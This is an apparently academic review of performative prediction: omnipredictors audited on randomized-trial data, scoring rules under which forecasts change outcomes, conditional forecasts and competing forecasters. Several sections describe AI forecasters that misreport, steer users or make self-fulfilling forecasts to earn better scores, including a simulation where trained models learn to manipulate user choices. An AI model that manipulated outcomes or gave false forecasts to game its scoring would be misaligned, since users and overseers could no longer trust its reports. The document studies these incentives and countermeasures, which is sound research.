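POI-Boost doesn't always recover p*. In the school example, the model gives students a 90% chance of graduating if they repeat a year. While the model recommends repeating, the algorithm lowers this estimate by 10 points a round. After at most three rounds the estimate is 60%, which is below the 70% for tutoring. The model now recommends tutors, and its estimate for them is correct, so the algorithm stops. It leaves the estimate for repeating a year at 60%, although the true chance is 20%.

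Because the model can leave such errors uncorrected, it can be simple even when p* is complicated. Kim and Perdomo prove that its size depends on ε, the number of decisions, and how hard the losses and rival rules are to compute, but not on the complexity of p*. They don't assume that outcomes respond weakly, smoothly or linearly to decisions, whereas earlier methods for finding performatively optimal models, including those of Miller and colleagues, relied on assumptions of this kind.

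The remaining errors matter if someone uses a loss that the developer didn't audit. Suppose the district now counts a loss of 0.3 for each tutor and nothing for a repeated year. Tutoring then has an expected loss of 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6, while the modelled loss of repeating the year is 0.4. Based on the model, the district would choose the repeated year, but its real loss is 0.8, which is worse than doing nothing. If the developer had included this loss in L, the audit would have caught the error.

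Users can therefore choose a loss after training, but only from a class that the developer fixed beforehand. Kehrenberg and colleagues similarly note in their survey that a learned response function may be inaccurate for some combinations of features and decisions, depending on how it was trained. They also warn that a method as flexible as POI-Boost can overfit its data.

### One trial instead of many deployments

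Step 1 requires the real loss of every rule in H. The direct way to find it is to deploy each rule and record the results, which is the expense that made performative optimality so hard to reach. Kim and Perdomo avoid this by using randomized-trial data, in which each person receives one of the m decisions with equal probability. For any rule h,

real loss of h = m · E[ℓ(x, d, y) · 1{h(x) = d}],

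where the average runs over the trial records, and 1{h(x) = d} is 1 if the person happened to receive the decision that h would have given them, and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the publisher runs a trial with 400 subscribers.

| Feature x | Reminder d | Subscribers | Renewals |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 100 | 80 |
| +1 | −1 | 100 | 20 |
| −1 | +1 | 100 | 20 |
| −1 | −1 | 100 | 80 |

The rule h₊ agrees with the trial in the first and last rows, where 40 of 200 subscribers didn't renew, so its loss for the publisher is 2 × 40/400 = 0.2. The rule h₋ agrees in the middle rows, where 160 didn't renew, for a loss of 0.8. A rule that sends everyone the reminder d = +1 agrees in the first and third rows and has a loss of 0.5. The publisher can calculate all three losses from the trial without deploying any of the rules.

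The identity holds because the trial assigns decisions regardless of people's features. The people whose assigned decision matches the one h would have made are a random 1/m of the population, and their outcomes are the ones h would have caused. Everyone else contributes zero to the average, so we multiply it by m.

The decisions don't have to be equally likely, as long as every person has a known, positive chance of receiving each one. One then divides each record's loss by the probability of the decision that the person received. If a school can afford tutors for only a fifth of the students in its trial, each tutored student's record counts five times and each untutored student's record counts 1.25 times.

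The identity also turns performative OI into ordinary outcome indistinguishability on the trial data, with the assigned decision as an extra feature and the reweighted losses as the tests. Decision OI is harder to translate because its tests also depend on the model's predictions for the decisions a person didn't receive.

We can audit all the rival rules with a single set of trial records, and the number of records needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules. The recommended rules, however, change from round to round in response to earlier records, and reusing those records could make a rule look better than it is. Kim and Perdomo's analysis therefore uses fresh trial records to audit the recommended rules in each round. Calculating modelled losses doesn't require recorded outcomes, since the model supplies the outcomes.

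If H is large, checking its rules one at a time may take too long. Kim and Perdomo turn the search into a standard learning problem called cost-sensitive classification, in which a learner assigns each person to a class, here a decision, and each assignment has its own penalty. For each trial record, assigning the decision the person received has a penalty equal to the modelled loss minus the real loss, and assigning any other decision has a penalty of zero. The rule with the lowest total penalty is the one whose real loss exceeds its modelled loss by the most. Each loss in L needs a second search, with the signs reversed, to find the largest error in the other direction. Cost-sensitive classification is hard in the worst case, but established software often solves it well.

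### Learning the response without a trial

In the publisher's trial, half the subscribers received the reminder that suited them less. A school may be unwilling to withhold tutors at random, but Kim and Perdomo leave open how to learn performative omnipredictors from ordinary records. In *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) studied the related question of when such records are enough to determine the response function.

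Records from a deployed model generally don't show how outcomes respond to each decision. If the model always makes the same prediction for people with the same features, the records show what happened to each kind of person under only one prediction. For example, if a school tutors exactly those students whose grades are below a cutoff, its records can't show how those students would have done without a tutor.

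Mendler-Dünner and colleagues identify three situations in which the effect of a prediction can still be learned:

- The deployed model adds some randomness to its predictions, for example to protect privacy.
- Predictions take only a few values, while the direct effect of the features on outcomes is continuous. A school can then compare students just above and just below a cutoff.
- The deployed model is more complex than the direct relationship between features and outcomes. Its predictions then vary in ways that this relationship can't explain, which helps to separate the two effects.

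In these cases, an analyst can fit an ordinary model that takes both the features and the earlier prediction as inputs, and use it to estimate the outcomes that would follow from deploying a new model. This works only if the organization recorded its predictions, and many datasets leave them out.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues also calculate how much an analyst's error can grow when the analyst ignores the predictions. Suppose the average outcome is some function of the features plus α times the prediction. The analyst fits outcomes to features alone while one model is deployed, and the organization then switches to another. The analyst's expected squared error rises by α² times the mean squared difference between the two models' predictions. If α is 0.5 and the predictions differ by 0.2 for everyone, the increase is 0.01.

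### Keeping the model from growing exponentially

An update to a recommended rule becomes part of the model. Computing p(x, d) after round t may therefore require finding which decision the previous version of the model recommended for x, which takes that version's probabilities for all m decisions. Each of those may in turn require all m probabilities from the version before. A program that makes these calls one by one needs about mᵗ of them. With three decisions, that is about 59,000 calls after ten rounds and 3.5 billion after twenty.

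Kim and Perdomo avoid this by having the model return all m probabilities for a person at once, as a vector q(x). The program starts with the vector (½, …, ½) and applies the updates in order. Each update changes only one entry, because a rule gives each person only one decision. For an update to a recommended rule, the program uses the current vector to find the recommended decision and adjusts the entry for that decision. The work per person is then proportional to the number of rounds multiplied by a polynomial in m.

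The two representations describe the same function, so returning a vector adds nothing mathematically. But without the vector, the proof that an omnipredictor exists wouldn't give one that anybody could run.

### Using the model in another population

A model that is accurate on average in one district may be inaccurate in another with a different mix of students. Suppose it overstates the chance of graduating with a tutor by 10 points for urban students and understates it by 10 points for rural ones. The errors cancel in a district with equal numbers of each, but in one where 80% of students are rural, the model understates the average chance by 6 points.

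Kim and Perdomo extend their guarantee to such shifts by giving each person a weight w(x), the frequency of people like them in the new population divided by their frequency in the old one. For a shift from the first district to the second, the weight is 1.6 for rural students and 0.4 for urban ones. The expected loss in the second district equals the expected value of w(x) · ℓ(x, d, y) in the first. The developer therefore adds these weighted losses to L and runs POI-Boost as before.

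The weights don't affect which decision is best, because multiplying all of a person's losses by the same positive number doesn't change the order of the decisions. So f_ℓ is the same rule in every district. A district can use the model without knowing how its students differ from those in the trial, as long as the developer audited weights that describe the difference. The guarantee also covers any mixture of the audited populations. Large weights mean that the new population contains many people of a kind that was rare in the trial, so they require more data and more rounds.

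This property is called universal adaptability, a term Kim, Kern and colleagues introduced in statistics in 2022. It covers changes in the population's makeup that the decisions don't cause, and it assumes that people with the same features respond to a decision the same way everywhere.

### How much of multicalibration carries over

In ordinary prediction, a developer can obtain an omnipredictor from multicalibration without listing the losses in advance. Kim and Perdomo looked for a similar method that works when predictions change outcomes, and found only a partial one.

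Multiaccuracy extends to the performative setting. For every rival rule h and decision d, it requires the model's average probability to be right among the people to whom h gives d, up to an error of at most ε after multiplying by their share of the population. This is enough for performative OI under any bounded loss that depends only on the decision and the outcome. The outcome then changes the loss by the same amount, ℓ(d, 1) − ℓ(d, 0), for everyone who receives d, so the model only has to be accurate about how many of them have outcome 1. Each decision adds at most ε to the error in the loss, so the total is at most 2ε if there are two decisions. The developer can therefore audit the rivals once for all such losses, instead of once for each loss.

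Calibration is harder to carry over. In ordinary prediction, the developer checks it by grouping people by a single predicted probability, which is all one needs to choose a decision. Here the choice depends on the probabilities for all m decisions, so the developer would have to group people by the whole vector of probabilities. If the model rounds each probability to one of ten values, there are 100 possible groups with two decisions and a million with six. Most of the million groups would contain too few people to check calibration.

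Kim and Perdomo propose a weaker requirement, adapted from the decision calibration that Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021 for outcomes with many categories. For every loss that depends only on the decision and the outcome, the requirement groups people by the decision the model recommends and nothing else, and the model must be right on average within each group. This implies performative decision OI for all these losses, so a model that also has multiaccuracy is a performative omnipredictor for them.

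Decision calibration is stricter than decision OI, which checks the loss ℓ only under the rule that is optimal for ℓ. Decision calibration also checks ℓ under the rules that are optimal for every other loss (*Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions*, 2025). The difference matters to the charity if it wants to know what will happen when the publisher follows its own recommended rule.

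The audit is the difficult step. A loss that depends only on the decision and the outcome consists of 2m numbers, one for each combination, and a simple search over a grid of such losses takes time exponential in m. If the search finds a loss that the model fails, the update is easy because the program only has to store those 2m numbers and the decision concerned. Kim and Perdomo therefore prove that a reasonably small omnipredictor exists for this class of losses, but they don't have a fast way to find it when there are many decisions.

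### Comparison with contextual bandits

Researchers have long studied how to choose decisions from features, under the name of contextual bandits. In each round, a learner sees a person's features, chooses a decision and receives a reward. Kim and Perdomo acknowledge that outcome performativity fits this description, with the reward as the negative of the loss. The reweighting identity is also well known in bandit research.

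They argue that the bandit formulation obscures the difference between the outcome and what somebody wants from it. If the publisher recorded only its profit from each subscriber, the charity might not be able to work out who had renewed. If the records include the outcome y, anyone can calculate a new loss from the old data.

If a trial records y, someone who has the records can use the reweighting identity to search H for the best rule under a new loss, without needing an omnipredictor. This works even for a loss nobody thought of before the trial. The omnipredictor is more useful to people who can't run a new search for each loss or who don't have the records, perhaps because those records contain private information about students. The rules it recommends may also do better than every rule in H, since f_ℓ doesn't have to belong to H.

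A bandit learner also usually gives fewer people the worse decisions than Kim and Perdomo's trial does, because it shifts towards the decisions that seem to work while it is still collecting data. The trial assigns decisions at random until the data are complete.

### Outcomes other than yes or no

Kim and Perdomo consider only yes-or-no outcomes, although they expect their definitions to extend to other kinds. If a district cared about test scores as well as graduation, the expected loss of a decision would depend on the whole distribution of scores, which a single probability can't describe.

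Farina and Perdomo's method for numerical outcomes in *Defensive Generation* could supply part of such an extension, because if the assigned decision is treated as a feature, performative OI on trial data consists of tests like the ones their method passes. But the paper doesn't model how outcomes respond to each decision. The only forecast its tests use is the one for the record being tested, while decision OI also needs forecasts for the decisions the person didn't receive.

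## The case for changing the scoring rule or the question asked

An organization that trains its own model can audit it against trial records. But many organizations get their forecasts from outsiders, such as a consultant or another company's AI system, and can only decide what to ask and how to reward the answer. Supporters of the fourth position still score forecasts for accuracy, as in loss minimization, but look for scoring rules or questions under which a forecaster gains nothing by influencing the outcome.

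A scoring rule scores a forecaster using the announced probability p and the outcome y, and higher is better. The rule is proper if a forecaster who believes the true probability is q maximizes their expected score by announcing q, and strictly proper if every other announcement has a lower expected score. Negative squared error, −(y − p)², is strictly proper. A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% expects a score of −0.21 from announcing 70%, −0.25 from announcing 50% and −0.30 from announcing 100%. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, is also strictly proper. Its negative is the usual loss for training language models. These guarantees assume that the announcement doesn't change q.

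### Why the best-scoring forecast is rarely accurate

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) shows that strictly proper rules can fail to deter manipulation when forecasts change q, and constructs a simple class of rules that avoids the problem in a model with audits. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) examines how far the best-scoring forecast can be from the truth.

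In one of their examples, a newspaper's AI system publishes the chance p of a bank run, and the true chance becomes

g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The self-confirming forecasts are 10%, 60% and 90%. Announcing 10% or 90% gives an expected squared error of 0.09, while announcing 100% gives 0.054, because a run then happens 94.6% of the time. The best-scoring forecast is therefore inaccurate, and also the worst for the bank.

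A short calculation shows why this is typical. Let V(p) be the expected score for announcing p when p is the true probability. For squared error, V(p) = −p(1 − p). Under any smooth proper rule V is convex, and announcing p when the true probability is q earns V(p) + V′(p)(q − p). If the announcement makes the true probability g(p), the expected score is V(p) + V′(p)(g(p) − p). At a best announcement strictly between 0 and 1, the slope of this expression is zero, which gives

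p − g(p) = g′(p) · V′(p)/V″(p).

The forecast is accurate only if g or V is flat at p. The bank in the first section meets this condition because its curve is flat around 90%. But Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the response curve is drawn at random from a smooth enough distribution, a best announcement between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being self-confirming.

The same formula limits the error. For squared error, V′/V″ is p − ½, so if s is the steepest slope of g, the best-scoring forecast is off by at most s/2. In the biased-coin example, s is 0.2, so the limit is ten percentage points, and the actual error was between six and seven. When the researchers tried many linear responses with two outcomes, the largest errors reached this limit for every slope up to 0.5. Across 948 random linear responses with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the announced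 and true probabilities was 0.10. A forecast is off by about 0.10 if it gives one outcome seven percentage points too much and another seven too little.

If s is below 1, there is only one self-confirming forecast, and the best-scoring forecast is within s/(2(1 − s)) of it. This limit is useless when s is close to 1. Suppose the true probability is 80% if the forecast is 80% or more, and falls by 0.97 points for each point the forecast is below 80%, so s is 0.97. Only a forecast of 80% is self-confirming, and its expected squared error is 0.16. A forecast of 0 makes the true probability 2.4%, which reduces the expected squared error to 0.024. That forecast is off by only 2.4 points, although it is 80 points from the self-confirming one.

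### A rule that shrinks the error

When there are only two outcomes, a different proper rule can make the error as small as one likes. By the formula, V″ must be large compared with V′ everywhere. If V(p) = e^(Kp)/K, then V′/V″ is 1/K, and the error is at most s/K. In the biased-coin example with K = 20, the best announcement for a person with x = +1 is 76.25%, and the event happens 75.25% of the time.

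However, the penalty for inaccuracy depends heavily on the true probability. With K = 20, misstating the probability by one point lowers the forecaster's expected score about 22,000 times as much when the truth is 75% as when it is 25%. A human expert would have little reason to be careful when the true probability is low, and a model trained on this score might learn almost nothing from such cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every proper rule with a similarly small error has this defect, and that the defect grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

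The rule still favours some self-confirming forecasts over others. V rises with p, so if p is the chance of bank failure from the first section, the rule favours 90% over 20%. If p is the chance of survival instead, the rule favours 80%, which is the same as a 20% chance of failure. Whoever sets the rule can therefore make it favour the safer forecast, but must know in advance which outcome is better.

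With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every response of a given strength, because a forecaster can shift probability between outcomes in directions along which V is level, and some responses reward such shifts. The error that the proof shows to be unavoidable is small, about 0.013 times the sensitivity of the response when that sensitivity is low. The true minimum may be higher, but the theorem alone doesn't exclude rules accurate enough for practical use.

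Other arrangements weaken the incentive without a special scoring rule. Oesterheld and colleagues show that when each trader in a prediction market has little effect on the price, the equilibrium price is close to a self-confirming forecast. An older proposal for oracles, AI systems that only answer questions, is to score a forecast only when nobody reads it.

### Asking what would happen under each action

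In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) change the question instead. In their example, a forecaster announces the chance of a large number of Covid-19 infections. If the announced chance is above 50%, policy makers impose social distancing and infections stay low. Otherwise, they don't impose it and infections are high, so no forecast is correct.

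Suppose the forecaster gives two numbers, one for each policy, and policy makers choose the policy with the lower number. The forecast "100% without distancing, 0% with it" is correct even after policy makers respond by imposing distancing, because infections stay low and the forecast for the other policy is still true. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change already publishes forecasts of this kind when it projects temperatures under several emissions scenarios.

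A conditional forecast removes the difficulty if the outcome no longer depends on the forecast once the action is fixed, a property that Boeken and colleagues call forecast-invariance. It can fail in two ways:

- The forecast may affect the outcome by another route. People who read an alarming forecast may stay at home even if nobody tells them to, so the number of infections without official distancing depends on what they read.
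- Something else may affect both the action and the outcome. Suppose officials also rely on hospital reports that the forecaster hasn't seen. After a reassuring forecast, they impose distancing only when the reports are bad, so infections under distancing are higher than after an alarming one.

Boeken and colleagues prove that these conditions are necessary as well as sufficient if we know only which quantities can influence which. If the forecast can still affect the outcome once the action is fixed, then for some ways it could do so, no conditional forecast is correct.

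The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a professor asking how much they would enjoy lunch at each nearby restaurant. A forecaster who predicts a disappointing meal at one of them may lead the professor to order something cheap there, which makes the forecast come true. Asking about each dish would prevent this. But more detail doesn't always help. Kehrenberg and colleagues note that a bank could forecast default separately for each interest rate. This would account for the effect of the rate, but not for applicants who change their finances to suit the model.

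Forecasters can also predict less far ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite a study of Covid-19 in Germany and Poland that was limited to short-term forecasts, so that policy changes the forecasters didn't yet know about would have little effect.

### The forecast that nobody checks

Even if a correct conditional forecast exists, rewarding forecasters for accuracy may not produce it. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with treatment A and 25% with treatment B, and the doctor gives whichever treatment has the higher forecast. An honest forecaster leads the doctor to choose A, with an expected squared error of 0.25. A forecaster who says 20% for A and 25% for B leads the doctor to choose B, which lowers the expected error to about 0.19. Nobody finds out that the forecast for A was false, because no patient receives A. Boeken and colleagues adapted these figures from Othman and Sandholm,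 who proved a general result in 2010. If the decision maker always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can ensure that a single forecaster leads them to the best one.

With stranger decision rules, the forecast with the lowest expected error can be wrong even about the chosen action. Suppose the doctor gives B only when the forecast for A is at most 40% and the forecast for B is at least 40%. Announcing 40% for both then has an expected error of 0.21, lower than the 0.25 from honest forecasts, although it overstates the chance of recovery under B by 15 points. Boeken and colleagues prove that no ordinary scoring rule, apart from trivial ones such as a fixed fee, is proper for every way of turning forecasts into actions.

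They offer two ways around this result. One is to reward the forecaster according to what the decision maker wants. If the forecaster earns 1 when the patient recovers and 0 otherwise, any pair of forecasts that ranks A above B is optimal, whether or not they are accurate. To make the forecast for A accurate as well, the doctor can add an accuracy bonus, but it must be too small to make a worse treatment worth recommending. The doctor therefore needs to know roughly how much the treatments differ. This works for the same reason as putting outcomes into the loss, and it requires someone to state in advance how much each outcome is worth.

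The other way is to stop rewarding predictability. Of the two parts of expected squared error, the outcome's own uncertainty and the squared gap between the announced and true probabilities, only the first rewards it. When many people receive the same action, the organization can estimate the gap alone. If n people received an action for which the forecast was p, and a fraction r of them had outcome 1, the estimate is

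(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

The second term corrects for luck. If the forecast was 25% and 30 of 100 patients recovered, the estimate is 0.0025 − 0.0021 = 0.0004, so chance alone would produce a miss of about five points. The method needs at least two people per action, which rules out one-off events. Like calibration, it treats all self-confirming forecasts alike, so it favours neither 20% nor 90% for the bank. It also doesn't detect the false forecast for treatment A, though the forecaster no longer gains from it.

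### Taking every action with some probability

A forecaster has a reason to be honest about treatment A only if the doctor might give it. Chen and colleagues proposed in 2011 that the decision maker take every action with a known, positive probability and divide the forecaster's score by the probability of the action taken. Kim and Perdomo use the same reweighting to audit rules on randomized-trial data.

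Suppose the doctor gives the treatment with the higher forecast 90% of the time and the other one 10% of the time. The weights cancel these probabilities, so the expected penalty is the sum of the errors for the two treatments, whichever one the doctor favours. An honest forecaster's penalty is 0.25 + 0.1875 = 0.4375. Forecasting 20% for A instead of the true 50% adds 0.3² = 0.09, and steering the doctor towards B no longer lowers the penalty.

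Randomizing without the weights isn't enough to make honesty the best strategy. Boeken and colleagues return to the example of the doctor with the 40% cutoffs, who now chooses by coin flip a third of the time. Announcing 40% for both treatments still gives a lower expected error than honest prediction, 0.22 against 0.24.

If randomization covers every action and the forecast affects outcomes only through the action, the data show what each action does, regardless of which forecast was in use when the organization collected them. Boeken and colleagues prove that one round of retraining then produces the correct conditional forecast, given unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit the truth, and that later rounds don't change it.

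Hudson objects that a decision maker often can't commit to an action that might be disastrous, and may not know the exact probability of taking it. Making that probability tiny doesn't solve the problem, because an action taken once in a thousand cases has its score multiplied by a thousand, and the average score is then unreliable without a great deal of data.

### Making forecasters compete

Hudson proposes asking two forecasters and rewarding each with their own score minus the other's. With squared error, each forecaster's reward is the rival's error minus their own. The outcome's uncertainty is part of both errors, so it cancels, and neither forecaster gains from a more predictable outcome. This has the same effect as estimating the gap, but works even if the event happens only once.

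In the simplest version, the doctor relies on the more hopeful of the two forecasts for each treatment. Suppose both forecasters correctly say 25% for B.

| Forecasts for A | Treatment given | First forecaster's expected reward | Second forecaster's expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both say 50% | A | 0 | 0 |
| First says 20%, second says 50% | A | −0.09 | +0.09 |
| Both say 20% | B | 0 | 0 |

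A forecaster who lies alone loses money because the honest rival still persuades the doctor to give A. If both lie, either can gain 0.09 by switching to the truth, so joint lying doesn't last. Exaggerating B also fails, because a forecaster who says 60% gets B chosen but then loses about 0.12 to a rival who said 25%.

Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the best action and both forecasts for it are correct. With two forecasters, this also holds if the decision maker averages the forecasts, provided the decision maker's preferences satisfy a standard condition that expected-utility maximizers meet. Among scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules of this kind work, so a developer is unlikely to choose one by accident.

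The guarantee is weaker for actions not taken. Forecasters gain nothing by lying about them but usually lose nothing either, although a large enough lie gives a rival the chance to get the action chosen and gain from the difference between their forecasts. A decision maker who needs accurate forecasts for other actions can randomize among them. With competing forecasters, the decision maker can randomize only among actions they would be willing to take if they knew the truth, so they never have to risk a disastrous one.

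Hudson tested the idea in a small simulation with eight actions, eight outcomes and eight variables describing the situation. A randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities, and a simulated user tended to choose the actions with the best forecasts. Training deliberately let the models learn how their forecasts affected this choice. Models trained on the ordinary logarithmic score became the most accurate about the action the user chose. But their accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's benefit stopped growing at about the same time. With competitive training, accuracy improved on both measures and the user's benefit kept rising. Competition also reduced manipulation in models that had already learned it. When the two competing forecasts differed slightly, competition reduced manipulation faster and further than preventing the model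 from learning how its forecasts affected the user's choice.

The theorems assume that the forecasters know the same things. Suppose the doctor averages the forecasts and the second forecaster, who knows nothing, says 50% for both treatments. If the first forecaster is honest, the doctor gives A and the first forecaster scores 0. If the first forecaster lies and says 20% for A, the averages are 35% for A and 37.5% for B, so the doctor gives B and the first forecaster scores 0.0625. Hudson considers the assumption less of a problem when both forecasts come from the same model, as they did in the simulation.

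### Conditional forecasts and the response function

For a person with features x, a forecast of the outcome under decision d is an estimate of p*(x, d), so a complete set of conditional forecasts is the same kind of object as Kim and Perdomo's model. Both require that the forecast affect the outcome only through the decision. Kim and Perdomo deal with a learner that may have too little data or fit the wrong kind of model, while the work on scoring rules deals with a forecaster who knows the answer but may have a reason to misreport it.

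Records of the actions people took can't rule out either failure for the actions they didn't take. Randomization can address both, because it produces outcomes for every decision. Competition avoids some of the drawbacks of randomizing, but it can only bring out what the forecasters already know. Suppose a school has only tutored students with low grades, and two forecasters trained on its records both wrongly believe tutoring wouldn't help anyone else. They would give the same forecasts and earn nothing from each other, and the school would continue not to tutor other students who would benefit.

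## Do these guarantees avoid rewarding self-fulfilling forecasts?

The four positions imply different advice for a forecaster whose announcement can cause a bank run. In an invented example about a different bank from the first section's, a regulator must publish one of four figures for the chance that the bank will fail within a year. If the regulator announces 10%, depositors stay fairly calm, but the actual chance of failure is 20%. The other three figures are self-confirming, so announcing 30%, 60% or 95% makes that the actual chance of failure.

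| Announced chance of failure | True chance | Squared gap between them | Outcome's own uncertainty | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 30% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.0475 |

The next table shows what the regulator would announce under each objective.

| Objective | Announcement | How often the bank fails |
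|---|---|---|
| Lowest performative risk, squared error | 95% | 95% |
| Performative stability, squared error | 30%, 60% or 95% | As announced |
| Performative multicalibration | 30%, 60%, 95% or any mixture of them | As announced |
| Performative omnipredictor, squared error | 95% | 95% |
| Performative omnipredictor, loss of 1 for failure | 10% | 20% |
| Smallest gap between announced and true chance | 30%, 60% or 95% | As announced |
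| Exponential scoring rule, applied to the chance of survival | 30% | 30% |

A regulator who minimizes performative risk under squared error therefore causes the run. Kehrenberg and colleagues say optimal models are typically more desirable than stable ones because they have the lowest possible risk, but here the regulator achieves the lowest risk by ruining the bank. In *Performative Power* (2022), Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner attribute the advantage of minimizing performative risk to a firm's ability to steer people "towards more predictable behavior".

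### Tests accept all three self-confirming forecasts

Performative multicalibration removes this reward, because self-confirming forecasts pass its tests no matter how uncertain the outcome is. The 60% forecast has five times the squared error of the 95% forecast, but both pass perfectly. A regulator who only had to pass the tests would gain nothing by causing a run.

The regulator would also face no penalty for causing one, because the tests accept all three self-confirming forecasts without ranking them. The tests also accept mixtures of these forecasts. If the regulator announces 30% for half of a large group of such banks and 95% for the other half, every weighted error is still zero on average, and 62.5% of the banks fail.

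Requiring stability gives almost the same list. After the regulator announces 30%, 60% or 95%, no other figure fits the resulting records better. Announcing 10% is borderline, because the bank then fails 20% of the time, which is equally far from 10% and 30%. That announcement is stable if it is compared only with the four permitted figures, but not if it can also be compared with a forecast of 20%.

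A test-based method's forecasts can depend on an arbitrary choice, such as which outcome the developer records as y = 1. Perdomo's version of K29 forecasts a 100% chance of y = 1 whenever it has no past errors to correct. Suppose a more fragile kind of bank is certain to fail if the regulator announces certain failure, and certain to survive if the regulator announces certain survival. If the developer records failure as y = 1, K29's first forecast is a 100% chance of failure. The bank fails, the error is zero, and K29 repeats the forecast for every later bank. If the developer records survival as y = 1, the same algorithm forecasts certain survival, and every bank survives. Neither forecaster makes any errors, so both pass every test.

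The estimate of the gap by Boeken and colleagues also treats all correct forecasts alike. They acknowledge that a correct forecast need not lead to a desirable outcome, and cite a 2025 paper by van Amsterdam and colleagues on accurate prediction models that become harmful self-fulfilling prophecies.

More tests of this kind wouldn't help. Suppose that, for some bank, forecasts of a 5% and a 95% chance of failure are both self-confirming. Swapping the labels "failure" and "survival" turns one forecast into the other, so any criterion that treats the two outcomes alike must rate the forecasts equally. The 5% forecast can rank higher only if someone specifies that failure is worse than survival.

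### The choice passes to whoever sets the loss

A performative omnipredictor lets its user specify this by choosing the loss. If the model has learned all four chances correctly, it recommends announcing 95% for squared error and 10% for a loss of 1 if the bank fails. A model with some wrong estimates must still give these two recommendations if it is an omnipredictor with an error below 0.1 and the rival rules include always announcing 10% and always announcing 95%. This is because, under each loss, every other announcement is worse than the best one by at least 0.1.

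Neither recommendation is what a depositor would want from an honest regulator. Kim and Perdomo point out that squared error doesn't measure how good the outcomes are, and that a loss which depends only on outcomes doesn't measure how accurate the forecast is. Under the second kind of loss, the regulator uses the announcement only to influence depositors. It falsely reassures them by announcing a 10% chance of failure, the figure that keeps them calmest, even though it knows from the model that the bank will fail 20% of the time.

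Kim and Perdomo suggest that users can choose a loss to balance forecasting against steering. An obvious way to do this is to add the two losses together, giving squared error some weight w:

expected loss = chance of failure + w × expected squared error.

The regulator never announces 30%, the safest honest forecast, at any positive weight w. Announcing 10% produces fewer failures than announcing 30% (20% against 30%) and a lower squared error (0.17 against 0.21). The misstatement adds 0.01 to the error, but the bank's lower chance of failure reduces the outcome's variance by 0.05. The regulator announces 10% when w is below about 6.1 and 95% when it is higher.

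A developer could single out 30% for this particular bank by changing the loss, for instance by adding a large penalty for announcing 10%, but would first have to know that 10% is false. No loss that depends only on the announcement and the outcome, apart from a constant one, favours honest announcements for every bank. For a given announcement, the expected loss is a straight-line function of the true chance of failure. Unless the line is flat, the expected loss is lower when the true chance is on one side of the announced figure than when it equals that figure. Under squared error, for example, the expected loss from announcing 10% is 0.01 + 0.8q, where q is the true chance. If 10% is true, the expected loss is 0.09. If the bank never fails after this announcement, the loss is 0.01, which is lower than for any of the three self-confirming figures in the table. The squared gap between the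 announced and true chances does measure honesty, but it is a curved function of q, so it can't be the expected value of any such loss.

Oesterheld and colleagues' exponential scoring rule can produce the answer depositors would prefer, if the regulator applies it to the chance of survival. The forecaster then chooses among 90%, 70%, 40% and 5%. With K = 20, the expected score for 90% is negative, because the true chance would then be 80%. The score is highest for 70%, so the forecaster announces a 30% chance of failure. As with the loss, someone must decide which outcome is better, but here that decision doesn't lead to a false announcement.

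Conditional forecasts can still lead to a misleading public forecast if the announcement is itself the action. Suppose the regulator privately asks two competing forecasters how often the bank would fail after each possible announcement. With the rewards that Hudson proposes, the regulator learns that announcing 10% leads to a 20% chance of failure, and that no other announcement leads to a lower chance. A regulator who wants to avoid failures then publishes 10%, knowingly misleading depositors even though the forecasters reported honestly.

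Hudson nevertheless sees an advantage in scoring rules that treat all outcomes alike, because nobody has to write down how much each outcome is worth, which Hudson describes as a famously difficult part of aligning AI systems with human values. In Hudson's scheme, the decision maker uses their preferences only to choose an action, whereas the user of an omnipredictor must express theirs as a loss from the audited class.

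### Keeping only announcements that the model expects to be true

An omnipredictor predicts what will happen after each announcement, so it contains the information needed to detect a false reassurance. The regulator could discard every announcement that differs from the model's predicted chance by more than, say, five percentage points, and then choose among the rest. With a correct model, this filter removes the 10% announcement and keeps the other three. Under the loss for failure, the regulator then announces 30%.

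The filter isn't part of Kim and Perdomo's method, and it works only with a loss that counts failures. Under squared error, the regulator would still announce 95%, which passes the filter because it is true. With a loss that counts failures, requiring a true forecast means that 30 banks in 100 fail instead of 20. If the regulator may publish nothing, and 25 banks in 100 fail when it does, it can avoid both the false statement and some of those 30 failures. The model can treat silence as a fifth decision, although the filter can't check it because there is no published forecast to compare with the model's prediction.

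For some banks, the filter would leave no announcement. If depositors panic whenever the regulator sounds calm, and the government rescues the bank whenever the regulator sounds alarmed, every figure on the list may be false once announced. Perdomo's randomized forecasters can still pass continuous tests in such cases because their errors cancel, but the individual announcements remain false.

The filter also creates a rule that nobody has audited. Kim and Perdomo's conditions cover the rival rules in H and the rules that are optimal in the model for each listed loss. The filtered rule usually belongs to neither group. Suppose H contains only "always announce 10%" and "always announce 95%", the listed losses are squared error and the loss for failure, and the model makes these predictions:

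| Announcement | Model's predicted chance of failure | True chance | Does an audited rule use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20% | Yes |
| 30% | 40% | 30% | No |
| 60% | 60% | 60% | No |
| 95% | 95% | 95% | Yes |

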